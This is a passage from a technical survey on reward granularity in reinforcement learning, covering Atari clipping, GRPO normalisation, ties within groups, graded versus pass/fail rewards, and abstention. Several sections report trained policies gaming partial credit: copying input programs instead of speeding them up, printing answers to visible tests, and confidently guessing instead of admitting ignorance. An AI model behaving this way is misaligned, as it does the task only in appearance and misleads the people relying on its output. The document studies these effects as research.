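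to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A designer might let Φ measure how close a robot is to its target, so that the robot earns credit for approaching and loses it again for retreating.

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. The step into a state adds γΦ of that state, and the next step subtracts the same amount because its reward is discounted by γ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the remaining term shifts the value of every policy equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

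*STARC* (2023) proves that, in a given environment, the only further change that preserves the ranking of all policies is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. Any other change that preserves the ranking must be a combination of these three. Random rounding similarly preserves the ranking because it doesn't change expected rewards.

Ordinary rounding is generally not on the list. It is harmless if the reward had only two values, as when 0 and 10 become 0 and 1, because that is just scaling. With more values, rounding still never reverses the order of two scores, but it changes the distances between them, and averages depend on those distances, as the example of A and B shows. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about comparison data without noise. Such data shows only which of two outcomes is better, which isn't enough to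 identify the best policy in environments with random outcomes.

The best policy can remain optimal even if rounding reorders worse ones, so the whole ranking doesn't have to be preserved. For example, if one action is at least as likely as any other to reach each reward threshold, rounding can't make another action better, although it may produce a tie.

### Atari games with and without clipping

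Rounding can change the best policy even without randomness, as long as rewards add up over time. They do in the Atari video games that researchers used to test early deep reinforcement learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, a network that learns to predict the future reward of each possible action. The reward was the change in the game's score, but during training every gain counted as 1, every loss as −1, and no change as 0. This let the same learning rate work in games with very different score ranges. The paper acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

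van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that an agent trained this way maximises how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can bring up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it is worth no more than eating a pellet.

Removing the clipping on its own didn't work, because the size of the learning updates then varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore introduced Pop-Art, which continually rescales the network's targets to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each time the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. With Pop-Art, the size of the updates varied by less than two orders of magnitude, and the goal was still the real score.

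In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored higher because its strategy was safer. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this result partly to short-sightedness, since both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds.

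Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. Its median score advantage was only 0.4 percent, but very large gains in a few games raised the mean advantage to 34 percent. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that clipping did so little harm because collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

Clipping changes both the scale of the rewards and the goal. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) helps separate these two effects. It trained single agents to play all 57 games and measured their median score as a percentage of human performance. Without Pop-Art, the agent barely reached 60 percent with clipping and stayed near 0 without it. With Pop-Art, it reached 110 percent with clipping and 101 percent without it. Most of the benefit of clipping therefore came from making the rewards similar in size, which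 rescaling can do without making different rewards equal.

Later Atari agents, including Agent57, mostly used another method, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their networks predict a compressed version of each action's value, so the targets stay small, but larger rewards still produce larger targets.

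## How reward levels shape policy-gradient updates

In the Atari experiments, clipping helped mostly by making updates similar in size across games. GRPO divides each group's advantages by the group's standard deviation for the same purpose in language models. This division changes little when rewards are pass/fail, but it can greatly magnify small differences between finer scores.

### One update on eight responses

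GRPO averages the usual policy-gradient terms, each a direction multiplied by an advantage, over a group of G responses:

update = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ).

Here ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction that makes response yᵢ more likely, and Aᵢ is that response's advantage. The formula leaves out the KL penalty and the limit on the size of each step.

The eight raw scores from the earlier example have a mean of 0.554 and a standard deviation of 0.247, so the response at 0.97 gets an advantage of (0.97 − 0.554)/0.247 = 1.68. With a threshold of 0.8, two responses get a reward of 1 and six get 0. These rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

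| Raw score | Raw scores | Four levels (1 to 4) | Median split | Threshold 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | −1.75 | −1.34 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 0.35 | −0.82 | −1.34 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.45 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 0.52 | −0.14 | −0.45 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 0.83 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 0.97 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 1 | 1.73 |

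The response that scored 0.61 shows the effect of the threshold most clearly. Raw scores reinforce it slightly, the median split reinforces it as much as it does the best response, and the 0.8 threshold penalizes it as much as it does the worst. The best response receives 56 percent of the total positive advantage under raw scores, 50 percent under the 0.8 threshold and 25 percent under the median split.

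With raw scores, responses near the middle of the group have almost no effect on the update, whereas the median split strongly reinforces the response at 0.55 and strongly discourages the one at 0.52. If the two responses give the same solution in slightly different words, these effects largely cancel, and the remaining update affects the policy's wording.

### Groups in which every response ties

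If each response passes independently with probability p, all G pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. A pass/fail group is therefore tied with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With pass/fail rewards and groups of eight, the probability that every response in a group gets the same reward is 0.8 percent at a pass rate of 50 percent, 43 percent at 10 percent and 92 percent at 1 percent. Doubling the group to 16 reduces the probability at a 10 percent pass rate from 43 to 19 percent, but requires twice as many samples.

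With more levels, the probability that a group ties is the sum of pₖ^G over all levels, and it depends mostly on the most common level. Suppose 10 percent of responses pass. Splitting the failures into two equal levels, each with 45 percent of responses, cuts the share of tied groups from 43 percent to 0.3 percent. If the extra level separates only the best failures, amounting to 10 percent of all responses, 80 percent of responses remain at the bottom and 17 percent of groups still tie. An extra level reduces ties most when it splits the level where most responses fall.

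The average pass rate is a poor predictor of how often ties occur. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 1 percent and the other half 50 percent, about 47 percent of groups tie, but applying the formula to the average pass rate of 25.5 percent gives only 9 percent. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) therefore measures the share of prompts whose groups contain any difference in reward. This share can be calculated for any reward, so it can also show how many more prompts would have such differences under a finer one.

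*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all responses in a group receive the same reward, the KL penalty, if there is one, provides the whole update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates.

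Ties also distort the advantages in the remaining groups. On a prompt with a 1 percent pass rate, a group of eight contributes to the update only if at least one response passes, so its apparent pass rate is at least 12.5 percent. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of at most 2.65, whereas the true pass rate would give 9.95. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that group-based training underestimates the advantage of correct answers to very hard prompts and overestimates it for very easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

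Several methods work around ties without changing the reward. DAPO resamples until it has mixed groups, GRESO predicts and skips uninformative prompts, and RL-ZVP builds advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token (*EP-GRPO*, 2026). Another method adds artificial failures to a group in which every response passed. Under the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), adding one failure to eight passes gives each pass an advantage of about 0.33, and adding eight gives 0.97. The paper finds that larger advantages do not improve performance.

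### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give small differences in reward as much weight as large ones. The rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 have the same normalised advantages as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this example to argue against the division when rewards are fine-grained. In its experiment, reward improved faster and peaked higher when the mean-subtracted rewards were multiplied by a fixed factor of 6 instead of divided by each group's standard deviation. Part of the faster improvement may come from a change in the average step size, which also depends on the factor chosen.

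When rewards are normalized within a group, the smallest possible reward difference can have the largest effect. If seven of eight responses tie and one scores a single step higher, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether the step is 0.001 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which estimates the standard deviation slightly differently and gets 2.47 and −0.35, warns that noise can decide the sign of such an update. It divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, so a group with small differences has a small influence. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes the same problem for a graded reward with two nearly equal levels, where groups containing only those two levels produce a large update.

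A pass/fail reward limits this distortion because it has no small differences to magnify. Among groups of eight containing both passes and failures, standard deviations differ by a factor of at most 1.51, according to a calculation in the same recommender paper. Finer rewards have no such limit.

In groups of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation quantizes the reward signal. The better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse −1, so the advantages preserve only the sign of the reward difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Replacing a pass/fail reward with a finer score in this setting reduces ties, but the policy still doesn't learn how large any difference was.

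### The objective behind the normalised update

For pass/fail rewards, the division amounts to training on a different objective. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, work it out for large groups. If a prompt's pass rate is p, a pass has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a failure −√(p/(1 − p)). Averaging over the group gives

√(p(1 − p)) × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the failures).

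If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the pass/fail rewards, √(p(1 − p)), its update would follow the gradient of the pass rate p. The division multiplies that gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average pass rate.

Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt every time, but they differ in how they trade off prompts that compete for the same parameters. Raising a prompt's pass rate by ten percentage points adds 0.48 to the arcsine objective if the rate starts at 1 percent, but only 0.20 if it starts at 50 percent. The arcsine objective is symmetric, so it also gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always solves.

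Small groups weaken this preference. As group size grows, the weight on the gradient of the pass rate approaches about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5. With eight responses per group, the expected weights are about 2.6 and 1.9, because in most groups at the lower rate all responses receive the same reward.

Researchers still disagree about whether dividing by the group's standard deviation is worthwhile. Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a study in which a version without the division was competitive with GRPO. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, also drops it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in computing advantages, the three methods differ only in how they treat the standard deviation.

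*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) proves that GRPO no longer follows any single objective when rewards have three or more levels. In a large group, the update is the gradient of the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For pass/fail rewards, the average determines the standard deviation, so the update still follows a single objective. With levels 1, 2 and 3, it does not, because an average of 2 can come from a policy that always scores 2 or from one that scores 1 and 3 equally often, and these have different standard deviations.

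Suppose a policy trained with groups of two moves from always scoring 1 to always scoring 3, and we add up each change in probability multiplied by its expected advantage. The total is 1 if probability moves directly from level 1 to level 3, and 2 if all of it passes through level 2. If the updates followed an objective, both totals would equal the change in that objective. Patel and colleagues find that the inconsistency shrinks as groups grow, so it may matter little in practice.

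### Reward variance and learning speed

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward can rank every response correctly and still teach slowly. They consider the variance of the reward over the responses that the policy produces for a prompt, averaged across prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

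(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. This happens because the gradient is small when likely responses have nearly equal rewards, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly during training.

Rounding can raise or lower the variance. The eight raw scores have a variance of 0.061. The median split raises it to 0.25 by moving half the scores to 0 and half to 1, and a threshold of 0.99 reduces it to zero. A pass/fail reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the current policy's pass rate, so the threshold that gives the fastest learning depends on what that policy can do. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the reward model that trains one policy fastest can be very slow for another.

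They tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, all normalised to the same scale, and used a larger reward model to measure true quality. One reward model ranked responses exactly as the larger one did but gave them closer scores, with a variance of 0.111. The others had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's response pairs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised true quality significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in true quality, though these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

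Higher reward variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward measures, including its errors. In one experiment, training on an inaccurate reward model with high variance beat training on the true standard for the first couple of passes. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under such models and could decline. In a second experiment, the publicly available reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, no corresponding gain in true quality.

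The theorem covers updates that are not divided by the standard deviation. Dividing restores an update's size when the variance is small, but it enlarges any noise in the scores by the same factor.

### Adding noise to discrete rewards

To avoid ties, *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random number to every discrete reward before GRPO normalises the group. Its experiments mostly use uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05, or normal noise with the same standard deviation, about 0.03. With this noise, eight failed responses almost never receive identical rewards.

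With normally distributed noise, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 89.1 to 90.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 48.0 to 52.6 percent on the harder MATH set. With noise, 1,000 training steps matched or beat 9,000 steps of ordinary GRPO. Earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, so Wei and colleagues also tested Llama and Mistral models, which also learned faster with noise. Noise of ±0.5 could reduce performance, and noise had no visible effect on a reward that was already continuous.

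The reason ReDit works is less clear. The dithering described earlier recovers detail because the noise is added before rounding. ReDit adds noise after rounding, so it can't show which of eight failures came closest to passing. In a tied group, the advantages are only noise, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them as large as advantages from real reward differences. At a pass rate of 10 percent, all eight attempts fail in 43 percent of groups, and each of these groups would produce a full-sized update in a random direction. These updates average out to zero over many groups, but they add noise to every step.

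Wei and colleagues cite a theorem by Razin and colleagues, arguing that noise raises the reward variance. But the theorem assumes exact gradients, which fresh zero-mean noise doesn't change. The proof that ReDit introduces no bias also omits the division that the algorithm performs. The paper's other suggestion, that random pushes make the policy explore more, is a more plausible explanation.

### One advantage per threshold

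Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO for noisy grades from 1 to 10. They had a language model grade eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, repeating the grading 16 times, and scored the agreement among the 16 rankings from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.61, well below the 0.9 they consider fairly consistent.

Their method turns each grade into a series of pass/fail rewards, one for each threshold k, and normalises each of them separately:

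Aᵢ = Σₖ (1[rᵢ ≥ k] − μₖ)/σₖ,

where μₖ is the share of the group that reaches k and σₖ is the standard deviation at that threshold. Thresholds that all or none of the responses reach contribute nothing. For the four-level version of the eight responses, this gives −3.31, −1, 1 and 3.31 for the four levels, nearly the same proportions as GRPO's −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

When one grade is an outlier, splitting the reward at thresholds, as ODRPO does, preserves the gaps between the other responses but gives the outlier more influence than it has under GRPO. Suppose four responses score 5 and four score 6, which gives advantages of −1 and +1 under both methods. Then a grading error turns one of the sixes into a 10. Under GRPO, the remaining sixes drop to 0 and the fives rise to −0.63, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.63. Under ODRPO, the gap stays at 2, because only the threshold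 at 6 separates a five from a six, and half the group still reaches it. But the outlier alone clears the thresholds from 7 to 10 and gains 2.65 at each. Its advantage grows to 11.6, compared with 2.53 under GRPO, and the remaining sixes fall to −0.51.

Patel and colleagues reduce this effect by giving more weight to thresholds that about half the group reaches. Across three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.469 under GRPO, 0.478 with unweighted thresholds, and 0.475 and 0.481 with two weighting schemes. A 4-billion-parameter model gained at most 0.007. Training took no longer per step.

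In theory, ODRPO also restores a consistent objective, a sum of arcsine terms, one for each threshold. However, the experiments rescale advantages across the whole batch, and the weighting scheme with the best average on both models depends on the group's median. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that both features break the theoretical guarantee.

### Grading failed answers

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) can distinguish between eight failures that all have a reward of 0, which neither noise nor separate thresholds can do. When every response in a group fails, another language model compares each one with a reference solution to find the first mistake. The response's score is the share of its steps before the mistake, so a five-step solution that first goes wrong at step 4 scores 3/5. An S-shaped function converts this score into a reward below 1, and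 GRPO then normalises the group as usual.

In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on stored responses from groups in which every answer had failed. Its score rose from 64.2 to 69.5 percent on one set of competition problems and from 17.1 to 20.4 percent on another, but fell from 83.6 to 83.0 percent on a third. Failed answers therefore contain a usable signal that a pass/fail reward discards.

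In ordinary online training, the method raised the average score on nine mathematics benchmarks for all five models. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 percent before training, 63.7 after GRPO and between 64.9 and 66.2 after training with the method, depending on the judge. The other four models scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than with GRPO. Results varied by benchmark, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 6 points higher than with GRPO on one but 4.5 points lower on another. With 16 attempts per problem, the graded version solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 19 for GRPO.

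The judge adds about 10 percent to training time while it is in use. Chen and colleagues used it only in the first three of twelve passes through the data, so the total overhead was at most about 2.5 percent. The method also needs full reference solutions, while ordinary GRPO uses only the final answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of finer levels from the benefit of extra information.

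Grading failed responses also reinforces wrong answers. If seven responses fail at the first step and one fails later, the one that fails later receives an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven failures. The update then makes that whole response more likely, including its mistake. A policy could also raise its score by adding trivial correct steps before the difficult one. Judge errors add noise. Chen and colleagues find that grading helps less when answers go wrong early or have little structure. Responses can still tie if they all fail at the same point, though this rarely happened in their experiments.

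## Partial credit and abstention when the reward is measured exactly

A language model that grades failed answers makes mistakes, so some of the distinctions it draws between them are noise. In many tasks, a program can instead measure the outcome exactly, such as how far a click lands from a button or how many tests a piece of code passes. Differences between these scores are real, so rounding them removes no measurement error. Rounding can still help or harm, because a higher score does not always mean progress towards what the designer wants.

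Extra reward levels above the pass mark rank successes, which matters when a bare pass isn't good enough in practice. When the policy almost never passes, extra levels below the mark matter because they rank failures.

### When a bare pass is not good enough

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* measures the effect of a pass/fail threshold in the earlier object-locating task. A network draws a box by choosing one of 50 values for each of four coordinates, which allows 6.25 million boxes. The overlap is the area shared by this box and the true one, divided by the total area they cover together. One policy trained on the overlap itself, and two others trained on whether it passed a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75, respectively. All three used the same learning rule, because the paper's method for graded rewards reduces to its pass/fail method when the reward has only two values. The table gives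 the approximate share of images on which each policy's box exceeded a given overlap.

| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap itself | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Each pass/fail policy matched the graded policy up to its own threshold and did worse above it. If a box 100 pixels wide has the right size but sits 33 pixels too far to one side, its overlap with the correct box is just over 0.5. The overlap is 0.75 at 14 pixels and 0.9 at 5 pixels. All three boxes earn the full reward when the lower threshold is used. A box policy can become nearly deterministic, unlike the thermostat, which had to allow for draughts. Once its boxes reliably pass, drawing them more accurately earns no extra reward.

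At the strict standards, the graded policy kept improving as more boxes were drawn per image during training, while the pass/fail policies levelled off. The stricter pass mark did not hurt performance at the easy standard, so if a designer has to choose one threshold, the higher one looks better here, provided the policy can reach it often enough to learn.

A graded reward did not guarantee a good result, however. GRPO and RLOO, a similar method that compares each sample with the average of the others, trained on the unrounded overlap with 1,024 boxes per image. Both did worse than the paper's method did with 16. The paper's method, TailRL, splits each small interval of reward equally among the samples that reached it. With N scores sorted from lowest to highest, the weight of the i-th is

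ωᵢ = ωᵢ₋₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/(N − i + 1),

starting from ω₀ = r₀ = 0, and the advantage is this weight minus the group's average weight. An interval that only one sample reached goes entirely to that sample. Among the eight responses in the earlier example, the one scoring 0.97 gets 71 percent of the total positive advantage, compared with 56 percent under GRPO with raw scores. The response at 0.61, which GRPO slightly reinforced, now gets a slightly negative advantage.

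On average, this update raises the expected best score among k samples for every k from 1 to N − 1, with weight 1/k. TailRL's gain over GRPO and RLOO was largest on images where a good box was rare because the object was very small or nearly filled the frame. On these images, TailRL reached an average overlap of 0.49, compared with about 0.30 for both baselines.

### When the policy almost never passes

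In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015) gave partial credit for early progress. They trained small networks to copy, reverse and add strings of digits by moving a read head over the input. A network earned 1 for each correct digit it wrote, and the episode ended at its first mistake, so the total reward was the number of correct digits before that mistake. A network writing random digits gets the first digit right one time in ten, but gets a whole ten-digit answer right once in ten billion attempts. A network also could not make up for an early mistake with correct digits later, because the episode had already ended.

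Even with this partial credit, standard Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, failed on most of the tasks. Zaremba and colleagues needed several changes, including one that made the value estimates independent of the length of the string. One difficulty was that the reward for a movement also depended on writing the right digit. The network learned which digit to write directly from the correct answers, and until it had, even the right movements usually earned nothing.

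In the drawing-tool study described earlier, the model used the point-marking tool almost three times as often once near misses earned partial credit. The strict pass mark of 10 pixels was hard to reach by chance, because a circle of that radius covers only 0.12 percent of a 512 by 512 pixel image. Under the graded reward, credit falls to zero only at 181 pixels from the target, so a point can earn some credit in up to 39 percent of the image.

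The effect on final performance was much smaller. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a second stage of training rewarded only correct answers, whatever tools the model used. After this stage, the model trained with the graded drawing reward answered 39.1 percent of chart questions correctly, compared with 37.9 percent for the one trained with the pass/fail reward. The average number of tool calls on these questions rose from 2.43 to 2.65.

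The same study kept a pass/fail reward for turning images the right way up. The policy chooses from only three rotations and two flips, so even a random attempt often succeeds and partial credit is unnecessary.

For the zoom tool, the study made the reward easier to earn without adding levels. It scores a crop by

2T / (2T + wE + M),

where T is the area of the target inside the crop, E the extra area around it, and M the part of the target that the crop misses. Lowering w from 1 to 0.1 makes extra background cheap. If the study's pass mark of 0.5 applies to this score, a crop containing the whole target can be up to 21 times as large as the target, instead of 3 times. Accuracy on a visual search benchmark rose from 42.9 to 46.3 percent, and tool calls from 2.13 to 3.20. This is a larger gain in accuracy than the graded drawing reward brought, although the benchmarks differ.

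*SWE-RL* (2025) compared graded and discrete rewards for training a 70-billion-parameter model on real bug fixes. The graded reward measured how similar the text of the model's change was to the developers' change, while the discrete reward gave credit only for an exact match. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to decide whether a repair works, the model fixed 34.8 percent of the bugs after training with the graded reward and 29.0 percent after training with the discrete one. Two programmers rarely write a fix in exactly the same way, so the discrete reward was almost always zero on harder bugs.

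A program can compute textual similarity exactly, but similarity is still only a proxy for a working repair. A correct fix that looks different from the developers' fix scores low, and a copy of their fix with one wrong character scores close to 1. The graded reward still did better here, probably because the exact-match reward also gives low scores to correct fixes that look different, and it offers much less to learn from.

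### When partial credit does not require progress

Partial credit helps only if earning more of it leads towards success. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a small model writes a path through a 17 by 17 maze. Half of the reward measures how much closer to the goal the path ends. The other half requires reaching the goal, and it shrinks the more the path exceeds the shortest possible length. A path that stops just short of the goal earns nearly 0.5, one that reaches it in twice the minimum distance earns 0.75, and only a shortest path earns 1.

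The researchers started training from several policies, the weakest of which found a shortest path about once in 10,000 attempts. With 16 attempts at each of 256 mazes per step, that policy would produce about one shortest path every two steps. GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from these weak starts, even though failed attempts could earn partial credit. TailRL did, because it gives the rare shortest path much more weight. When the starting policy succeeded more often, the three methods had similar single-attempt results.

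In another experiment from the same paper, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to rewrite slow programs so that they ran faster. A wrong program earned 0 and a correct one earned its speedup, so copying the input earned partial credit of 1. At the start, 74.4 percent of rewrites were wrong, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster. Because of the partial credit, models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the input instead of speeding it up. More than 98 percent of their programs were correct, and the average reward settled just below 1.

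Copying made sense given the model's ability at that point. If an ambitious rewrite works one time in ten and then runs four times as fast, it earns 0.4 on average, while a copy always earns 1. The policy therefore stops attempting rewrites before it can get better at them. TailRL produced more wrong programs but kept attempting rewrites, and its average reward rose to 2.92. With 1,024 attempts per program, its best rewrite ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, while the best from GRPO and RLOO were no faster.

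A pass/fail reward could also have removed this trap by passing only correct programs that ran clearly faster, so that copies earned nothing. But many groups would then have been tied, since 71 percent of groups of 16 contain no faster program if every problem starts at the average rate of 2.1 percent. The paper did not test this option.

Programming exercises also allow partial credit, because a program can pass some tests and fail others. *CodeRL* (2022) used four levels: −1 for code that doesn't compile, −0.6 for code that crashes, −0.3 for code that fails any test, and 1 for code that passes them all. *RLTF* (2023) added credit for the fraction of tests passed. The developers of DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model released in 2025, went back to a strict pass/fail reward. They argued that partial credit encourages a model to print the answers to visible tests or to handle only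 the simple cases.

The fraction of tests passed can also give very different programs the same reward. Suppose the correct output is "no" in six of ten tests. A program that always prints "no" scores 0.6, and so does a sound program that is too slow for the four largest inputs. The sound program may need only one change, while the other has to be rewritten from scratch. Whether partial credit helps thus depends on the tests. Passing more of them is good evidence of progress if each test checks a separate part of the task, but not if one constant output passes most of them.

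In the question-answering experiment in *Knowing When to Ask*, replacing exact match with word overlap as the training reward hardly changed average accuracy, but the results differed by subject. Accuracy rose from 40.4 to 41.6 percent on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 percent on MuSiQue, two sets of factual questions that require several searches. It fell on school mathematics and on questions about financial tables. All these accuracies are exact-match scores, whichever reward the model trained on.

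Word overlap is usually measured by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. F1 gives reasonable partial credit for names. If the right answer is "Barack Obama", the answer "Barack Hussein Obama" gets 0.8. For numbers, F1 mostly rewards formatting. If the right answer is "4.2 million", the answer "4.7 million" gets 0.5 because the word "million" matches, even though the number is wrong.

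Verma saw partial credit both help and fail in one project, a language model that searches for information before answering. The agent first plateaued with a single reward, and using F1 along with changes to the training algorithm raised its performance. Later, training on F1 alone collapsed in a setting where training on a reward with several components did not. Verma's remedy for rewards with several components was to make credit for the other components depend on correctness. Zaremba and colleagues similarly end an episode at the first wrong digit. Both rules stop a policy from collecting partial credit indefinitely while getting the main task wrong.

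### Tiers compared with continuous scores

If a fine score is exact and does track progress, rounding it into a few tiers should only lose information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL*, found the opposite. Their method, Sweet Spot Learning, uses the reward

R = C + 0.2 S,

where C is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and S is a tiered score between 0 and 1. In tasks that involve clicking on a screen, S is 1 near the centre of the target, falls to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in successive zones towards its edge, and is 0 outside. In mazes, Sudoku and other grid puzzles, the method divides the grid into nine blocks and rates each by how many cells match the solution. The table compares average scores for a 3-billion-parameter model.

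| Reward | Short screen tasks | Long screen tasks | Grid puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass/fail | 75.6 | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| Continuous | 79.2 | 52.5 | 32.1 |
| Pass/fail plus tiers | 82.4 | 57.1 | 39.3 |

The largest difference was in Sudoku, where the model solved 31.0 percent of puzzles when trained with the tiered reward, 17.3 percent with the continuous reward and 15.5 percent with pass/fail. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the tiered reward's lead over the continuous one shrank to just under 2 points in each of the three categories.

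Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to rounding, but their tiered reward also includes a pass/fail term worth five times as much as the tiers, while the paper describes the continuous rewards without such a term. For Sudoku, the continuous reward counts the matching cells, so a grid with two wrong digits earns nearly as much as a solved one. Under the tiered reward, a failed grid earns at most 0.2 and a solved one earns at least 1. This gap could explain much of the result. A fairer test would compare two rewards that both add the same 0.2-weighted score to the pass/fail term, with the score rounded in only one of them.

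They also report that the variance of the gradient was 2.1 to 3.5 times higher with continuous rewards. That figure is hard to interpret without the size of the average gradient. Halving every reward, for example, cuts the variance to a quarter but also halves the average gradient, so the policy learns no better. They say the variance is higher because subtracting the group's mean amplifies small differences, such as the difference in reward between clicks 45 and 50 pixels from the target. But subtracting a mean doesn't change the differences. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify them, as described earlier, but the formula in the paper doesn't include that step.

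Comparing different numbers of tiers is more informative, because only the granularity changes. Average success on screen tasks was 66.9 percent with two tiers, 70.5 with four and 69.6 with eight, so going from two to four clearly helped. The difference between four and eight is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was 1.2 to 1.8 points in the paper's other experiments, so it doesn't show that eight tiers are worse than four. These results fit the diminishing returns calculated earlier.

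In the Sudoku experiment, about 8 percent of training attempts scored above 0.7 on the blocks without solving the puzzle, typically because the model repeated digits in a row or column that crossed several blocks. The pass/fail term keeps the reward for such grids below that of any solved grid. But when no attempt in a group solves the puzzle, the block score alone determines which attempts the update reinforces.

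### Why pass/fail grading rewards guessing

A pass/fail reward can also give the same score to outcomes that differ in kind, not just in degree. Most importantly, it gives 0 to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance.

Suppose a model's best answer to a question is right with probability p. Under pass/fail grading, answering earns p on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

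OpenAI illustrated the problem with results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly, got 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly, got 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

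With a penalty of c for a wrong answer, 1 for a right one and 0 for abstaining, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

p > c/(1 + c).

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent. In general, the penalty that matches a required confidence t is c = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the required confidence in the question itself, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess.

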